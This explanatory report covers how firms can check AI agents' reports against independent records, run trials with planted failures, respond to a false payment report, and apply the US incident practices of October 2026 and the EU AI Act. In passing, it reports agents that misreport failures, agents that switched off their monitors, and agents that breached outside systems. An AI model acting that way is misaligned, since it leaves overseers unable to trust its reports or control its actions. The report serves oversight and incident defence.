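But raw readings need a lot of interpretation. Southern Water found 162,289 possible spills over three years in unchecked data from a single monitor at each of its spill points. Ofwat asked it to look more closely at ten works that accounted for roughly 9,500 of these, or nearly 6% of the total, and the company verified 2,178 spills there. Some of the difference may come from monitors signalling several times during one long spill, but a regulator reading the raw feed would have seen more than four times as many events as there were spills. The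 raw data still pointed to a real problem, since about three-quarters of the verified spills broke the terms of the permits.

False alarms would take up much of a regulator's time even if the sensors were very good. If 300 works each sent a reading every 15 minutes, the regulator would receive about 10.5 million readings a year. If one in a thousand were a false alarm, it would have about 29 to look into every day. The regulator could have software or an agent sort them, but it would then need to check what that software or agent had dismissed.

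The company usually still installs, cleans and calibrates the sensors. In a wider review of its sites, Southern Water found 991 problems that breached or might breach its permits, and the largest group, 182, concerned monitoring equipment and systems. An accurate sensor can also be misleading. When staff emptied a works with tankers, a flow meter at the outlet would have correctly shown no flow.

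A second meter at the inlet would let the regulator compare the flow entering the works with the flow leaving it, as one can with power at a substation. A small works that takes in 2 liters of wastewater a second receives about 43,000 liters in six hours. If none comes out, the works must have stored it, recirculated it or sent it away by road, and the regulator can ask which.

Most regulators would probably find continuous data most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Inspectors could take their own samples on dates the company doesn't know, choosing some works at random and others because their readings look odd. Regulators also have to decide how to treat gaps in the data. Counting every gap as a failure would penalize a small works that really does run dry at night, but counting gaps as passes would encourage companies to leave more of them. The European program avoids both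 problems at very little cost by requiring the company to come back and take the sample another day.

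## Deciding to deploy, and responding to a false report

Once a firm knows which records it can obtain, it can start to decide what work to give an agent. It should decide separately for each type of action, because the same agent may be a reasonable choice for paying small invoices but a bad one for changing suppliers' bank details.

### Sorting actions by harm and evidence

The decision to deploy depends mostly on how much harm relying on a false report would cause, and on whether an independent record would expose the false report in time. The grid below combines these two factors and shows where one action from each field falls.

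| If the report is false | A record confirms or refutes it before anyone relies on it | A record exists, but the check comes later | No independent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is small and easy to undo | The agent acts alone, and software checks each report | The agent acts alone within limits, and software matches its reports to the record. **Accounting:** paying a $400 invoice from an approved supplier | The agent may do the work, but nobody certifies it on the agent's word |
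| The harm is serious or hard to undo | A person approves the action, and the next step waits for the record. **Utility:** opening a breaker so that a crew can repair a line | A person approves the exact action beforehand and checks the record the same day | A person does the work, or repeats it independently. **Engineering:** confirming that a roof beam's supports match the drawings |

The rows describe the harm from a false report, which can be much worse than the harm from the action itself. Opening a breaker is routine and easy to reverse, but a false report that it is open could kill someone. The beam check is in the last column because no record would show that the agent compared the drawings with its model.

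Small errors add up when an agent repeats them. An agent that pays 200 invoices of $400 each day spends $80,000 a day. If the firm checks payments against the bank's record every evening, it risks about one day's payments. If it checks only once a month, the agent could send 21 working days' payments, or $1.68 million, to the wrong place before anyone notices. Payments checked monthly therefore belong in the lower row, even though each invoice is for only $400.

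A firm can also make an AI's actions easier to check. It could switch on a log that its document store already offers, or hold payments overnight so that software can check them before the money leaves.

### A trial alongside existing staff

In the first stage of a trial, staff do the work as usual while the agent does the same work on copies of the documents. The firm investigates every difference, since the error may be the staff's. But the agent sends no payments at this stage, so the firm can't learn whether it reports payments truthfully. In the second stage, the agent acts after a person approves, and the firm checks every report against an independent record.

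The firm should decide how many reports to check and how many misreports to allow before it starts the test. To show with 95% confidence that the misreport rate is below 1%, it needs 299 reports with no misreports, or 473 with at most one. If the firm plans on 299 but extends the test to 473 whenever it finds one misreport, an agent with a misreport rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

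Ordinary work may include few of the failures that lead to false reports. If a tool fails in 2% of jobs, 299 jobs will include only about six failures. The firm should therefore cause some failures deliberately, for example by locking a file or removing an invoice. If the agent reports all of 59 planted failures, the firm can be 95% confident that the agent fails to report fewer than 5% of failures like them. An agent that failed to report 63%, the average in Guo and colleagues' broken-tool tests, would have less than a 1% chance of reporting even five in a row.

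Staff misdescribe their work too, so the firm should check their reports the same way it checks the agent's, to learn what error rate it already accepts. If clerks misreport 1.5% of payments and the agent misreports 0.5%, the agent may be an improvement. The firm would still need to look at which payments the agent gets wrong, because one error that it repeats for the same supplier may cost more than a clerk's scattered typing errors.

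A consensus report from an international meeting in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including validated deployment and interruptibility, which means that people can stop the agent. A trial can test interruptibility directly by having somebody withdraw the agent's access in the middle of a job, then check the payment gateway's log for any requests that got through afterward.

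Good results justify giving the AI more authority only over the kind of action the firm tested. Three hundred correct reports on small payments are little evidence that the AI will report correctly on changes to bank details.

### When a change reopens the decision

The results also apply only to the system the firm tested. According to Zhao, a firm needs separate evidence that the deployed agent is the one it documented. The version fields in the log can provide that evidence if they match the firm's documentation. Zhao notes that a draft US standard on AI documentation covers only data sets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A firm that follows the draft could therefore document its model thoroughly but miss that an approval step had been removed.

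A new tool can change an action's place in the grid. If the agent gains permission to edit the approved supplier list, the list is no longer an independent check on its payments. A new model may not change the grid, but it makes the trial results out of date. The firm can repeat the planted failures on the new version fairly quickly, and require approval for each action until it has enough reports from live use.

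An agent that files 30 reports a day produces 299 in ten working days. An agent that files 20 a month takes about 15 months, and the supplier may replace the model several times before then. A firm with so few reports will never learn much about rare misreports from a trial, so it should keep checking every report, which is not much work at 20 a month.

### When an auditor has doubts

A firm that wants to reassure others may ask for an assurance report on its agent. If the practitioner can't give a clean conclusion, they give a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. The choice depends on whether they found something wrong or lack evidence, and on whether the problem is pervasive, meaning roughly that it could affect the conclusion as a whole.

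Suppose the firm claims that every payment the agent made in March had a valid approval.

| What the practitioner has | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| A sealed log from the agent, and no other record of the payments | No opinion (a disclaimer) |
| Bank and approval records for everything except one small account | Qualified: the claim holds except, possibly, for that account |
| Proof of unapproved payments, all to one supplier and large enough to matter | Qualified: the claim holds except for those payments |
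| Proof of unapproved payments throughout the month | Adverse: the claim is false |

The sealed log is the hard case because nothing is visibly wrong with it. The practitioner has found no unapproved payment, so an adverse opinion would be unfair. A qualified opinion would be too generous because it implies that the practitioner knows which part of the claim is in doubt, when a payment missing from the log could belong to any supplier on any day. A disclaimer therefore fits best, although a practitioner who saw the problem early should probably have declined the work.

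Asking for limited assurance wouldn't solve this. The practitioner would do less work but would still have no evidence of completeness. The firm could instead claim only that nobody has changed the log's entries since the software wrote them, and it might well get a clean conclusion on that. But a lender who saw only the words "clean conclusion" could easily believe it covered the payments.

### The first steps after a misreport

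Suppose a supplier phones on June 18 to say it has not received a payment that the agent logged as complete on June 11. The firm should first save the outside records, because some may soon be deleted. If the payment gateway keeps entries for only 90 days, those from April 1 will be gone at the end of June. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should hold copies of the gateway log, the grant log, the bank's record, and the agent's own log and settings.

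The firm then stops the agent or narrows its authority. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that an agent's access tokens can remain valid after somebody ends the program. The firm has to revoke them. It should also check the gateway for unfinished jobs, since the agent may have sent only 30 of the 60 payments in a batch. At a treatment works, operators would take control of the pumps before cutting off the agent.

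Next, the firm finds out which other reports could be wrong for the same reason. Here, engineers discover that the harness records "paid" whenever the bank's reply times out. Any agent that uses the same harness could have the same fault, whatever model it runs on.

### How far back to go

The firm should recheck everything since the last date on which independent evidence showed the log was right. It has several dates to choose from.

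| Date | Event | Is it safe to start here? |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | The misreport that the supplier noticed | No, because there may be earlier ones |
| May 6 | The firm switched to its current model | No, because the fault is in the harness |
| April 22 | The last harness update | Only if a test shows that the previous version lacked the fault |
| March 31 | The last full reconciliation with the bank, with every item explained | Yes |

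The recheck therefore covers April 1 to June 18, or about 3,100 payments at 1,200 a month. Software can match these to the bank's record. If it finds 11 invoices that the log lists as paid but the bank never paid, the firm pays them and corrects its accounts.

The answer would be different if the agent had falsely claimed to compare suppliers' bank details with the approved list. The March reconciliation showed that money moved as recorded, but it didn't test whether the agent made the comparison. The firm would have to redo the comparisons back to the last time somebody tested that check, or to the day the agent started work if nobody ever had. A person or separate software should do this, not the agent.

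The firm also has to tell the people who relied on the false reports. If nine of the unpaid invoices date from April and total $46,000, the end-of-April accounts understated both cash and unpaid bills by $46,000. The firm should send corrected figures to any lender that received those accounts if the difference could affect the lender's decisions, and it should tell its auditor about the fault in any case.

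When people could be in danger, the warning comes first. If an agent falsely reported that it had run every load case for a roof now under construction, the engineer should call the builder the same day, before anyone redoes the calculations.

### The US practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents don't act as intended or authorized. The document is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it "may also apply to deployers". It uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

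The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized control of physical equipment. OpenAI's agents that switched off their monitors would very likely qualify, but an addition error in a balance sheet probably would not, even if a bank lent money because of it. The definition also excludes actions caused by an attacker's instructions, such as text hidden in an invoice. A firm needs a broader trigger for its own response, and any misreport that somebody relied on would be a sensible one.

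National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes all ten practices, which fall into five stages. Most of the practices also apply to a firm that only uses an agent.

| Stage | What a user firm can adopt | What usually falls to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit the agent's access, route its traffic through a monitored gateway, run drills, and have leaders accept the risk before work starts | Prevent unauthorized copies of the model |
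| Detect | Define what each agent may do, and keep monitors and logs out of its reach | Monitor the model's full reasoning |
| Respond | Keep time-stamped logs, including refused requests, and pause similar agents | Preserve the model and its training records |
| Recover | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and record the remaining risk | Retrain the model without making bad behavior harder to detect |
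| Report | Tell affected parties and meet legal reporting duties | Share transcripts with the affected firms |

To detect an agent acting outside its limits, an organisation can plant decoys called "canaries". An accounts department could add a fictitious supplier that no genuine invoice names, so that any attempt to pay it would raise an alarm. The agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts of an incident and cross-checking those facts with AI models from a different family.

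Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the document neglects firms that use agents. It lists the model, the harness, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but omits logins, grants and access tokens, where a firm that rents an agent may have its best evidence. Mitiga, a security vendor, has an interest in selling that kind of monitoring, but the point is consistent with the case for independent records.

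The article also explains why a firm can't depend on prompt notice from its supplier. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. A firm that keeps its logs for a typical 90 days could lose its evidence before it hears about an incident. It should keep the relevant logs for longer and write a notice deadline into the supplier's contract. Participants in a NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on notice and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

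### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital in the Act as adopted in 2024 describes safety components as systems that directly protect people or infrastructure but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. An agent that monitors for dangerous pressure would probably count as high-risk, while one that adjusts pumps to save electricity might not. The chlorine-dosing agent is harder to classify because dosing protects health but is also part of running the treatment works.

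Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and a "filter" can exempt some systems on the list of high-risk uses. A firm that uses the filter must assess its own system and still has registration and monitoring duties. Bookkeeping and structural design are not on the list, so most agents in those fields will probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

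Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for critical infrastructure uses start on December 2, 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they cover systems already in service by then only if the design changes significantly afterward. A water company that starts using an agent in early 2027 and replaces its model in 2028 should find out whether the replacement counts as such a change. It is unclear how the duties apply to public authorities, which matters because many water utilities are publicly owned.

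As adopted, the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents involve outcomes such as death, serious property damage or this kind of disruption. A utility that uses the system must tell the provider about a serious incident without delay. A false report that an operator catches in time would not qualify, so the firm needs its own list of near misses.

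### Audits of developers, and who pays for a loss

A supplier may offer an audit of its own safety practices as evidence that its agent is dependable. The October practices recommend such audits, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the audits would cover control, monitoring and incident detection. An auditor could find all of these in good order at the developer without learning anything about the payments an agent handled for a customer. The customer chose the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and only the customer's records show what the agent did with them.

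According to Zhao, evaluation records can't show whether a test result will carry over to a new deployment. A buyer can use a developer's audit to choose between suppliers but still needs to run its own trial.

It is still uncertain how courts and insurers will treat losses from an agent's false report. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a firm used AI reasonably, and the definition of a control incident to appear in insurance questionnaires. A firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its professional liability policy covers such losses. It should also answer the questionnaire carefully, because the insurer may test an answer such as "A person approves every payment" after a loss, and a false answer could put the cover at risk.

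The same lawyers suggest having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, which can keep some documents out of court. That may be prudent, but it is a poor reason to delay telling a lender that the figures it has are wrong.

### Waiting or starting small

A firm could reasonably wait before deploying agents. Nobody has measured how often agents misreport in live accounting, engineering or utility work, and a firm's own trial results can go out of date with each new model. Bengio and colleagues report that some of their ten principles are well established while others, especially for systems of several agents, are still research problems. Official guidance for firms that use AI is also incomplete. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still considering a guide to malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI. A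 firm that waits a year may get better agents and clearer rules, and lose only what the agents would have saved it that year.

But a firm can use a few hundred small payments to learn, at little risk, how often tools fail in its own offices and which mismatches its records produce. It can't learn this by waiting. Bengio and colleagues also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a firm can use ordinary controls without waiting for new research. Its employees may already be using agents without a gateway or a separate account.

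For actions in the top row of the grid that leave an independent record, starting now seems better because a mistake does little harm and the firm will find it. For serious actions with no independent record, waiting is better because experience with the agent would not reveal which of its reports were false. A firm that waits can still set up the gateway and the separate accounts, and measure how often its staff misreport. These steps are useful even without an agent, and the firm would have to take them before its first trial anyway.
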